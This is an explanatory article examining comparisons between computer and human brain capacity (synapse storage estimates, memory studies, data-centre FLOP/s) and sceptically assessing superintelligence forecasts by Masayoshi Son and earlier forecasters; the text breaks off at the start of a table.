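# Comparisons of computers with the human brain, and scientific scepticism about near-term superintelligence

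## What is being compared when a computer is set beside a brain?

People have compared computers with the human brain since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s. They usually compare numbers for how much each can store or compute. Some forecasts of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, start from machines catching up with the brain on these measures. Whether that inference works depends a good deal on which quantities are compared.

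### Brains, chips and models

By a common estimate, the human brain has 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that acts on other neurons at connections called synapses. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or about one thousand to twelve thousand per neuron. A neuron fires at most about 200 spikes a second, while an ordinary processor runs at some two billion cycles a second. Synapses vary in strength, and learning changes their strength, so the brain is not simply a digital device, even though its spikes are close to all-or-nothing.

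A computer's work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP counts the total number of operations and FLOP/s counts operations per second, though writers also use "FLOPS" for either. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Researchers try to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks with the right software, without assuming that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. These estimates take the software as given, although developing it is a large part of the problem.

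Today's AI models consist mostly of parameters, which are numbers set by training. Training runs a great deal of data through the model and adjusts the parameters until its outputs improve. Running the model means using the finished parameters to do a task, such as answering a question or writing a program. The computation used in training is a total, measured in FLOP, while estimates of the brain's computation are rates, in FLOP/s, so comparing the two requires choosing how many seconds of brain activity to count. People often compare parameters with synapses because both are adjustable strengths, but a parameter is one number, and it is much less clear how many numbers are needed to represent a synapse.

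Storage capacity is how much information a system can hold, measured in bits (one yes-or-no each) or bytes (eight bits). A computer keeps most of its information in large, cheap, slow storage, and only a little in the fast memory next to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second, and it can matter more than storage capacity or the speed of arithmetic. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. To produce each word or piece of a word, the accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, built for this kind of arithmetic) must read all of them. If its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, a single user gets at most 20 pieces a second, however fast the chip can multiply. A brain doesn't separate storage from processing in this way, because a synapse both stores some of what the brain has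 learned and takes part in the computing. So a machine could hold more bytes than a brain and still be using far less of its memory at any moment.

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), does nearly all intellectual tasks as well as people do. The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Both definitions concern what a system does rather than its size, so an argument that starts from bytes and FLOP/s needs further steps to show that a system meets either one.

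### The argument from capacity

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. The brain has a measurable capacity for storing and processing information.
2. Computers are reaching that capacity, or have already passed it.
3. A machine with the brain's capacity can have the brain's abilities.
4. The software that turns the capacity into those abilities will follow soon after the hardware.
5. Human-level AI soon becomes superintelligence.

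Any of these five steps can fail even if the others hold. The brain may not have a single capacity to measure, and estimates of its storage and computing power each vary by several factors of ten. Chips may stop improving before they reach the brain's capacity. Raw capacity may be the easy part of matching a brain. Powerful enough hardware could exist for fifty years before anyone works out what to run on it, and an AI that matched people might go on roughly matching them for a long time. These doubts compound even for someone who finds each step likely. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

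The conclusion could still be true if a step fails. Superintelligence could arrive by a route that does not depend on any comparison with brains, in which case even a serious error in step 1 would not delay it.

Speakers most often leave out step 4, the software, because it is easy to go from saying that a computer "can have the brain's abilities" to saying that it "will have" them. One prominent technology investor has put forward a version of the argument with this omission.

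### Son's transistor count

Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has made the argument from capacity openly and with figures. In *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*, which sets out what he told shareholders in 2010, he compared brain cells to transistors, the microscopic switches that make up chips. He claimed that brain cells have "exactly the same mechanism", with synapses that are either on or off, as transistors are. The human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells. Using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, he calculated that one chip would hold more than 30 billion of them in 2018, and said he had got the same answer 20 years earlier. He also predicted that memory would grow a millionfold in 30 years.

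Slides from SoftBank Group (2015) show the number of transistors rising from three billion in 2010 to 30 billion in 2018 and three quadrillion in 2040, which would be 100,000 transistors for every brain cell.

Son's argument rests on a quantity that can be checked, but it is an odd one to use. He described synapses as the switches and then counted cells. His slides show the transistor count growing 100,000-fold in the 22 years after 2018, or tenfold every 4.4 years. Counting 10^14 to 10^15 synapses instead of 30 billion cells would make the target 3,300 to 33,000 times larger. On the same curve, the transistor count would then match the brain's count between 2033 and 2038 instead of in 2018. Synapses also vary in strength, which makes them a poor match for on-off switches.

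After Son gave a speech in Barcelona in 2017, Futurism's *Son's Predictions* raised a smaller complaint about the count, that 30 billion is well below the usual figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain. Son thought this didn't matter, and on his own terms he was right, because on a curve that steep a factor of three shifts the predicted date by about two years. When growth is exponential, errors in steps 1 and 2 have little effect on the date, which is probably why people who argue this way seldom worry about them.

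It does not support step 3. Son told the Barcelona audience only that he thought machines with a million times more "binary systems" would be smarter than people, and Futurism reports no further reason. He had said more about software in 2010, when he imagined "brain computers" that would gather knowledge and write their own programs, though he expected it to be 300 years before people took such machines for granted. By 2017 his timescale had shortened to 30 years, by which time he expected computers to have an IQ of 10,000, against a human average of 100 (Total Telecom, 2017).

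Futurism traces that IQ to the comparison of transistors with neurons, but it is hard to see how that comparison could yield an IQ. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, on a scale where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is usually 15 points. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, where there are no people to compare it with.

He was certainly serious. According to Fortune (2017), he told an audience that the "brain cells" in chips would outnumber human neurons in 2018, then said, "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM," the British chip designer.

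### "10,000 times smarter"

Reports of Son's speeches since 2023 mostly give multiples of human intelligence instead of discussing transistors. In October 2023 he forecast that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, according to Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). TechSpot's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here* adds that he expected AI to reach 10,000 times human intelligence within 20 years. In June 2024 he shortened that timeline, telling shareholders that AI could be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035 (AI News, 2024).

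The figure of 10,000 has stayed the same, but what it multiplies has varied. In *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, Daniel's (2024) account of the June 2024 speech, the comparison is with the most intelligent person on the planet. In Republic World's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, which covers a conference in Riyadh, it is with a human brain. SoftBank (2024) quotes Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the group's Japanese telecoms business and makes the comparison with humankind as a whole. With about eight billion people alive, humankind has about eight billion times the intelligence of one brain, if intelligence adds up across people at all. Read literally, the 2023 forecast of ten times humanity by 2030 is therefore about eight million times higher than the 2024 forecast of 10,000 times one brain by 2035. Son presumably did not mean to lower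 his forecast that much. Miyakawa also expected that known methods would soon be unable to measure the machines' intelligence, so it is unclear how anybody would check the figure of 10,000.

Son's more recent claims still draw partly on the brain. Quartz reported that in his 2024 speech he pictured superintelligent models working together like neurons, but this analogy doesn't support the 2035 date. In June 2025 he came closest to the capacity argument of his 2010 to 2017 speeches, writing in SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo* that processing power and speed "may translate into raw intelligence", though he added that compassion matters more. In December 2025 he told South Korea's president that the gap between a human brain and a goldfish's is 10,000 times, and that people would be the fish in comparison with super AI. *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (Lee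 and Hotham, 2025) quotes no quantity behind the ratio, such as neurons or synapses. As reported, "10,000 times smarter by 2035" is a slogan, and Son's earlier capacity argument doesn't produce that number or that date.

By June 2026, Son had changed his forecast and his reason for it. Quartz (2026) reported from a CNBC interview that he now expected superintelligence "in the next two years" because people at OpenAI had told him that one AI model was designing another. *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward* (Ono, 2026) reported that a month later he called 2040 "the world of superintelligence", but he was describing that year's economy and did not say when superintelligence would arrive. By June, SoftBank had put $34.6 billion into OpenAI. That investment is good evidence that Son was sincere, but also a reason to discount his forecast a little, since he was calling for trillions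 more in investment every year.

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and xAI, made a similar forecast in June 2026. In a reply to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on X, he wrote that AI would probably surpass the sum of human intelligence within four or five years, according to Techlusive (2026). The report includes no argument from him for the forecast and no explanation of how to add up human intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a comparable claim about the intellectual capacity inside data centres.

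In June 2025 a New York Times alert announced that Meta was preparing an AI lab to pursue a hypothetical system exceeding the powers of the human brain. In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist and writer Dean Burnett (2025) asked what "powerful" could mean. In physics, power is the rate of using energy, measured in watts. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a large language model needs orders of magnitude more, so every working AI system is already more powerful than a brain in this sense, simply by being less energy-efficient. Burnett doubts that Meta or the newspaper meant this, but he argues that the phrase allows almost any reading and is uninformative unless someone specifies the quantity being compared.

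That seems right, and it rules out multipliers that don't name a quantity. It doesn't apply to Son's 2010 argument, which named its quantity but has other problems. Burnett also calls "smarter" objectively meaningless, because scientists struggle to quantify intelligence even in people. This is too strong, since one can instead ask whether a system does a particular job as well as the people who do it for a living. That question is often hard to test, but it is meaningful.

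### Capacity and measured ability

One way to forecast a machine's ability is to project its capacity, in transistors, bytes or FLOP/s, and infer ability from that. Another is to measure what machines can already do and project that forward. For example, a forecast can use the length of the programming tasks that machines can finish, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

A computer can have as much capacity as a brain without having the brain's range of abilities. A data centre with the FLOP/s of a thousand brains may do nothing but process payroll. A model might also do an accountant's work on hardware far below any estimate for the brain, in which case the estimate would have been no guide to the computing power that accountancy needs. Forecasts based on capacity also depend on different evidence from forecasts based on ability. If neuroscientists found that synapses store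 ten times as much as they had thought, every date derived from the brain's storage would shift, but a projection from programming tasks would not. Discovering that the programming tests were full of faulty questions would change only the projection.

Son's June 2026 remarks compare AI with people by ability. Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*, which draws on the same CNBC interview, reports his prediction that AI will outdo people in 70 to 80% of fields over the next few years. Testing that claim would require an agreed list of fields but no figure for the brain. His evidence was second-hand, and OpenAI confirmed only a weaker claim. Its spokesperson declined to discuss unreleased models and pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, early versions of which had helped staff diagnose the model's own training runs, manage its deployment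 and evaluate its tests. Helping engineers in this way falls short of designing a successor, but it is an observed case of a machine doing part of that work, which a transistor count is not.

Many forecasts conflate a model's ability with the amount of hardware available to run it. Son's text of June 2025 moves within a few paragraphs from the number of ARM chips in the world, more than 325 billion, to OpenAI models that can pass PhD-level exams. The exam results are evidence of ability, though only as good as the exams, while the chip count bears on how many copies of such a model someone could afford to run.

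## How much information can a human brain store?

Published estimates run from a few hundred megabytes to several petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, or 10^15 bytes). They differ so much because some researchers multiply the number of synapses by the bits each could hold, while others test how much people remember. People who say that computers have passed the brain's memory are relying on one of these methods, usually without saying which.

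### Bits per synapse

Something with N distinguishable states can store log2 N bits, so a switch stores one bit and a dial with 16 distinguishable settings stores four. Calculating this for a synapse requires knowing how finely the brain sets the synapse's strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found a way to measure this in rats, described in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*.

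The measured synapses sit on spines, which are tiny knobs on a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Synapses with bigger spine heads are stronger. Occasionally one neuron's axon (its output fibre) forms two synapses on the same dendrite of another neuron. Both synapses then have the same history of incoming signals and of activity in the receiving cell, so if the brain set strengths perfectly, the two spine heads would be the same size. Any difference in size therefore measures the brain's error in setting strengths.

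Bartol and colleagues used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories of facts and events. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and held 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines complete enough to measure. It contained ten usable pairs of spines in which one axon touched the same dendrite twice, and the team added seven such pairs from two other rats. The median variation in spine size within a pair (standard deviation divided by mean) was 8.3%. When one axon touched two different dendrites, the variation was 39%, and those spines were no more similar in size than spines paired at random.

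The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The remaining problem was how many distinct sizes fit into that range, given an error of 8.3%. Bartol and colleagues spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right one of two neighbouring sizes 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size is then about 17% larger than the one below it:

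number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26, and log2 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

The widely repeated estimate of 4.7 bits comes from a small sample, seventeen pairs of synapses from three rats. But the number of bits depends on the logarithm of the number of sizes, so it is less sensitive to error than it might seem. If the true variation were twice as large, there would still be about 14 sizes and 3.8 bits. A bigger concern is that 26 sizes carry 4.7 bits only if all of them are equally common. If most synapses fell into a few sizes, they would carry less. In 2024, Samavat and colleagues, from the same group, revised the estimate using Shannon's information theory, which accounts for how common each size is.

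At 4.7 bits per synapse, a human brain with 10^14 synapses could store 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes, and one with 10^15 synapses could store about 590 terabytes. This range reflects only uncertainty about the number of synapses. The calculation also assumes that synapses throughout the human brain store as much information as those in one part of a rat's brain.

The 590-terabyte estimate also leaves out the information in which neurons a cell connects to. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts this separately, as the logarithm of the number of places where a new synapse could grow. If a synapse could have formed on any of 1,000 nearby cells, its location would hold about 10 bits, twice as much as its strength. So 590 terabytes isn't strictly an upper limit, even if every other assumption is right.

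### Where the petabytes come from

In January 2016 the Salk Institute, where part of the team worked, announced the result in a release headed *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*. Under the headline *Human memory capacity comparable to entire Internet, study shows*, Bryan County News reported that Salk scientists had found that the human brain can store one petabyte, as much as the whole World Wide Web. In *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought*, Popular Science attributed its byte figure to a press release and doubted that the figure, which was based on rats, could be applied to people. It also mentioned a neuroscientist whose estimate was higher, between three and five petabytes.

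The scientific paper gives bits per synapse but no total for the brain. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain would need 1.7 × 10^15 synapses to store one petabyte, which is above the usual range. The popular petabyte figure therefore comes from taking the highest usual synapse count and rounding up.

The "10 times" figure is also odd. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* explains that the comparison is with an earlier model in which synapses came in three sizes. Going from three sizes to 26 is nearly a tenfold increase, but it only triples the storage per synapse, from 1.6 bits to 4.7. If the tenfold claim came from counting sizes, it overstates the gain in storage.

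An even more popular figure, 2.5 petabytes, appeared six years earlier in a magazine column, *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* The psychologist Paul Reber was answering a reader who had asked whether the brain could fill up. He said it would not, because 2.5 petabytes is enough for three million hours of television. That was a reasonable reply to the reader, but the figure is a weak estimate. Reber assumed one billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, while the usual counts are 86 times higher for neurons and at least 100 times higher for synapses. With only a trillion connections, each would have to store 20,000 bits to reach 2.5 petabytes. Reber justified the high figure by saying that neurons combine so that each helps with many memories, but he showed no calculation, and he said in the same column that nobody knows how to measure the size of a memory.

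The highest estimate dates from the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann arrived at 10^20 bits, or about 12,500 petabytes, by adding up every impulse that the brain conducts in a lifetime. His method measures how much data the brain transmits rather than how much it stores, like judging the size of a disk by all the data that has ever passed through its cable.

### What people remember

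Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, took the other approach in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through. He reanalysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which subjects read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took tests, many of them true-or-false or multiple-choice so that even a vague memory would help. Often a second group who had never seen the material took the same test, and Landauer used the difference in scores to work out how much the first group had remembered. He then divided that amount by the time they had spent studying.

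People retained about two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime that adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

Converting a test score into bits requires assumptions. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that, for picture recognition, Landauer assumed the brain stores each picture as a random code and calculated how long the code would have to be to produce people's accuracy. He got 10 to 14 bits per picture. For words, he used a dictionary study of Stanford students' vocabulary and got 30 to 50 bits each. Mollica and Piantadosi note that all his methods gave roughly 10^9 bits, and that his estimate drew a detailed published critique, to which he replied. Merkle thought the estimate was accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and pointed out that Landauer had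 not measured skills such as riding a bicycle.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that everything an adult knows about English amounts to 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of this comes from a guess about word meanings. They assume 40,000 words and idioms with 300 bits of meaning each, which makes 12 million bits. The sound of the words adds 400,000 bits and syntax under 1,000. Their bounds run from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, so the total could be off by a factor of about ten, far less than the factor of a million needed to reach terabytes.

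Merkle based a version of the argument from capacity on Landauer's small estimate. Storing a few hundred megabytes was feasible in 1988, and he suggested that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". That condition refers to software, which Son did not mention.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates from behaviour that people take in and use information at about 10 bits a second in nearly everything they do. Its standard example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second. Typists type much more slowly when copying random letters, which suggests that they rely on this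 predictability.

Some other activities also have rates close to 10 bits a second. A record-holder in "5 Minute Binary" memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, just under 5 bits a second. One blindfolded speedcuber inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it, and since a cube has about 2^65 arrangements, he took in about 12 bits a second. But Zheng and Meister's own table also includes higher rates, with speech at 39 bits a second, reading at 28 to 45 and object recognition at 30 to 50.

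The rate counts only what affects the task. In an example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), hitting a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while hitting the same key slightly harder does not. By contrast, the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The senses gather roughly 100 million times as much information as people act on, a ratio that Zheng and Meister say may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

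Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 80 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would accumulate 2.5 × 10^10 bits, or about 3 gigabytes. At 50 bits a second, the total would be 16 gigabytes. Cook (2026) reports in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that Zheng and Meister estimate that a century of continuous learning would yield less than 4 gigabytes, while the synapses could hold about 50 terabytes.

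The brain may also absorb a great deal unconsciously that no typing test would reveal. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which rewired part of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens learned perfectly that lines came only within 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, they learned log2(180/40), or about two bits. This argument works well for simple statistics of the visual world, such as orientation and colour, but it is less convincing for the thousands of faces and voices that people learn to recognise without trying. Still, Landauer's figure of 10 to 14 bits per picture suggests that even those would not add up to terabytes.

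### Why the two methods disagree by a factor of millions

The highest estimate, 590 terabytes, is 4.7 million times the lowest, Landauer's 10^9 bits. Even the closest estimates from the two methods, 59 terabytes and 3 gigabytes, differ by a factor of almost 19,000. If both methods were right about what they measure, the brain would use between 100,000 and a million synapses for every bit a person remembers.

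These estimates measure different things. Landauer's figure is a rate of learning multiplied by a lifetime, so it estimates how much a person learns before death, not how much the brain could hold. It also includes only information that shows up in a test. Synapses that detect edges in the visual system or keep a person upright hold information too, some of which may have been there since birth. Landauer's figure leaves this out because it would not help anyone recognise a picture they had seen before.

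A more serious problem with the synapse count is that a brain can't necessarily retrieve all the information that distinguishable synapse sizes could encode. Bartol and colleagues used an electron microscope to tell 26 sizes apart, whereas a brain has to rely on spikes. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* makes the more general point that only an ideal observer with direct access to the synapses could reach the limit set by the number of synaptic states. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* uses a fairer measure. It takes the patterns a model network recalls, calculates how much information they share with the patterns it was given to store, and divides that by the number of synapses.

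Noise is one reason why the retrievable amount is smaller. A synapse often fails to pass on a spike. For a synapse that responds to one spike in ten, Bartol and colleagues calculated that averaging out the randomness to a precision of 8.3% takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second. For one that responds half the time, it takes 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. They were explaining how the brain could set synapse sizes so exactly, but reading the sizes back is subject to the same randomness, and they say a single spike is not enough to do it. People recall things in about a second, so recall presumably pools weak evidence from a great many synapses at once. If so, retrieving each bit requires a great many synapses.

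That pooling is a form of redundancy, and so is any arrangement that lets memories survive the loss of cells. A thousand copies of a fact take up a thousand times the space without adding to what a person knows. Merkle made this objection to synapse counts in 1988, arguing that having many synapses doesn't imply that all of them contribute to memory.

Memories also interfere with each other, because each synapse takes part in many memories and adjusting it for one disturbs the others. Saving a new file on a disk, by contrast, leaves the old files unchanged. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, studied synapses with a limited number of settings, in which new memories automatically overwrite old ones. They found that such a network can still store about as much as one whose synapses vary without limit, provided that the number of synapses per neuron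 stays below a critical value, which is comparable to the numbers found in biology. The limited settings may therefore do little by themselves to reduce storage capacity.

The brain also has no addresses like those on a disk. A computer can read whatever is stored at location 4,096 using only that number. People find a memory by its content, starting from a cue such as a smell or half a name, and retrieving the memory changes it, as Alcorn and Thompson (2010) taught students at Edinburgh in *Inf1-CG Memory 3*. A person can't use a memory that no cue retrieves, even if every synapse involved is intact. Nobody can scan a brain and list everything stored in it, so nobody can check a storage estimate based on synapse counts against the brain's contents.

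Some biologists doubt that synapses hold long-term memories. Cook lists evidence against the standard view, much of it collected by Gershman. Most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid an odour still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis breaks down the relevant synapses. Cook proposes that cells store memories through the machinery that controls which genes are active. He calls part of this speculation, and most neuroscientists still think synapses store memories. But if he were right, the figure of 4.7 bits per synapse would not measure the brain's capacity for long-term memory.

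How the factor of millions divides up among these causes is an open question.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers can fill an AI model until it holds no more, which they can't do with a brain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of random symbols. Each string had 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per symbol and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. The better the model predicts a string after training, the fewer extra bits it takes to write the string down with its help. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored.

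As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They regard this as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

Each parameter in these models took up 16 bits, so a structural estimate like those made for synapses would have put its capacity at 16 bits, more than four times the measured figure. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the measured capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits on average. Counting distinguishable states therefore overstates usable storage even in a machine that reads every parameter exactly and never misfires. The gap between structural estimates and measured storage appears far larger in the brain, which is some reason to think that noise, redundancy and the limits of memory tests account for more of the brain's gap than inefficient packing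 does.

The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on what a model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. The lower end comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits when the task was to memorise random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, each estimate for the brain translates into a size of model:

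| Basis of the estimate | Bits | Bytes | Parameters holding as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landauer's lifetime total | 10^9 | 125 megabytes | 280 million |
| 10 bits a second for 80 years | 2.5 × 10^10 | 3 gigabytes | 7 billion |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes | 130 trillion |
| 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10^15 | 590 terabytes | 1,300 trillion |

Morris and colleagues mention a fairly small 2024 model with eight billion parameters. If their figure holds for a model hundreds of times larger than the ones they filled, this model can store 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for everything a person learns in a lifetime according to the behavioural estimates, but too small by a factor of at least 16,000 according to the synapse count.

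## Have computers caught up, and did they do so when forecasters said?

The largest AI data centre of 2026 is equivalent in arithmetic speed to between one and a million human brains. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the brain, because the data centre's capacity is known to well within a factor of two.

### One cluster, counted in brains

Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator in AI data centres since 2023, does about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Take a cluster of 200,000 of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the hardware behind AI, estimates that a Memphis data centre called Colossus 1 reached this size in February 2025. Such a cluster can do

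200,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The cluster's equivalent in brains depends on how much computing it takes to match one brain. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. The cluster equals 200,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and a fifth of one brain at 10^21.

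Its fast memory totals 16 petabytes. Estimates based on synapse counts put a brain's memory at 59 to 590 terabytes, so this is enough for only 27 to 270 brains. A single H100 has as much processing power as a brain, by Carlsmith's median estimate, but only 1/700 to 1/7,000 as much memory.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a newer, more powerful Memphis site belonging to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its roughly 110,000 GB200 and 330,000 GB300 chips, both newer Nvidia designs, match the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, and the site cost an estimated $35.8 billion. On 16-bit numbers it does about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, equivalent to 1.1 million brains by Carlsmith's median estimate, or just over one brain if a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. By the higher estimate, which Carlsmith thought was very probably too high, the largest sites went from a fifth of a brain to a whole one in about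 16 months. Epoch AI gives the site's speed as 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s because it counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which the chips do twice as fast.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, above Colossus 2 by electrical power. But Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

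According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes of fast memory, a GB300 has about 288, and each can read its memory at 8 terabytes a second. Those capacities give Colossus 2 about 116 petabytes of fast memory in total. The table compares these figures with those for the brain, a large hard disk and a large AI model.

| Quantity | One brain | Machine or model | Number of brains |
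| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing | 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s | Colossus 2: 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.1 to 1.1 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 59 to 590 terabytes a second | Colossus 2: 3.5 million terabytes a second | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| Fast memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | Colossus 2: 116 petabytes | 200 to 2,000 |
| Storage | 59 to 590 terabytes | One hard disk: 30 terabytes | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Synapses or parameters | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | Kimi K2, an open model from 2025: 10^12 parameters | 0.001 to 0.01 |

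The bandwidth row is the least reliable. A brain has no separate memory to read from, so its figure is only an equivalent. It assumes that each synapse receives about one spike a second and that each spike uses all 4.7 bits the synapse might store.

Kimi K2, in the last row, may also be well below the largest models, since the companies behind the leading closed models mostly keep their parameter counts secret. Existing hardware could hold a model with more parameters than the brain has synapses. At one byte per parameter, Colossus 2 could hold about 10^17, at least 100 times the number of synapses in a brain. Nobody has trained a model anywhere near that size, because larger models cost more to train and run.

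All these memory comparisons use synapse counts. If a person instead learns about 3 gigabytes in a lifetime, as the behavioural estimates suggest, one H100 can store what about 25 people learn.

Whether computers have caught up with the brain depends on which quantity is compared and which estimate of the brain is used. The largest clusters have passed the brain in processing power on nearly any estimate, and in fast memory by a wide margin. A single chip has passed it only on some estimates of processing power, or on the behavioural estimates of memory. A model with a trillion parameters is far behind the brain if each parameter counts as one synapse.

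These are also peak figures, and real programs usually achieve much less. A big site may not use all its computers for one task. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, and Epoch AI warns that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest cluster for training AI.

Epoch AI counts worldwide sales of AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s through 2025. Using Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain, those chips could do the processing of 20 million people, or about a quarter of one percent of humanity. At 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, they could do the processing of 20 people.

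### What the early forecasters predicted

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started estimating the brain's processing power in the 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple computer vision. His 1974 estimate was 10^12 operations a second, he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated how much computing it would take to match the retina, scaled that up to the whole brain and got 10^13. When he redid the scaling ten years later he got 10^14.

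In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the brain's level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he set the target ten times higher but still expected home computers to reach it before 2030. The date held steady because the cost of computing had been falling faster than he expected. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s they seemed to be doubling every 12 months.

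Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a lower bound and added an upper bound of 10^17, for a simulation that models every neuron individually. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12, about six doublings below the lower bound and 16 below the upper. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected computers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to another ten years before they had such machines to themselves.

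Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, was more optimistic about the trend. In an article for Scientific American, he wrote that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, then every two years, and was now doubling every year. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010 and that $1,000 would buy as much around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he gave "around 2020" for personal computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, lowers the estimate to about 10^16. In the book, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain around 2020.

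### Did the hardware arrive on time?

The supercomputers mostly did. The $1,000 machines have done worse.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Predicted date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988: $10 million supercomputer | 10^13 | Before 2010 | Held: 2004, for about $6 million |
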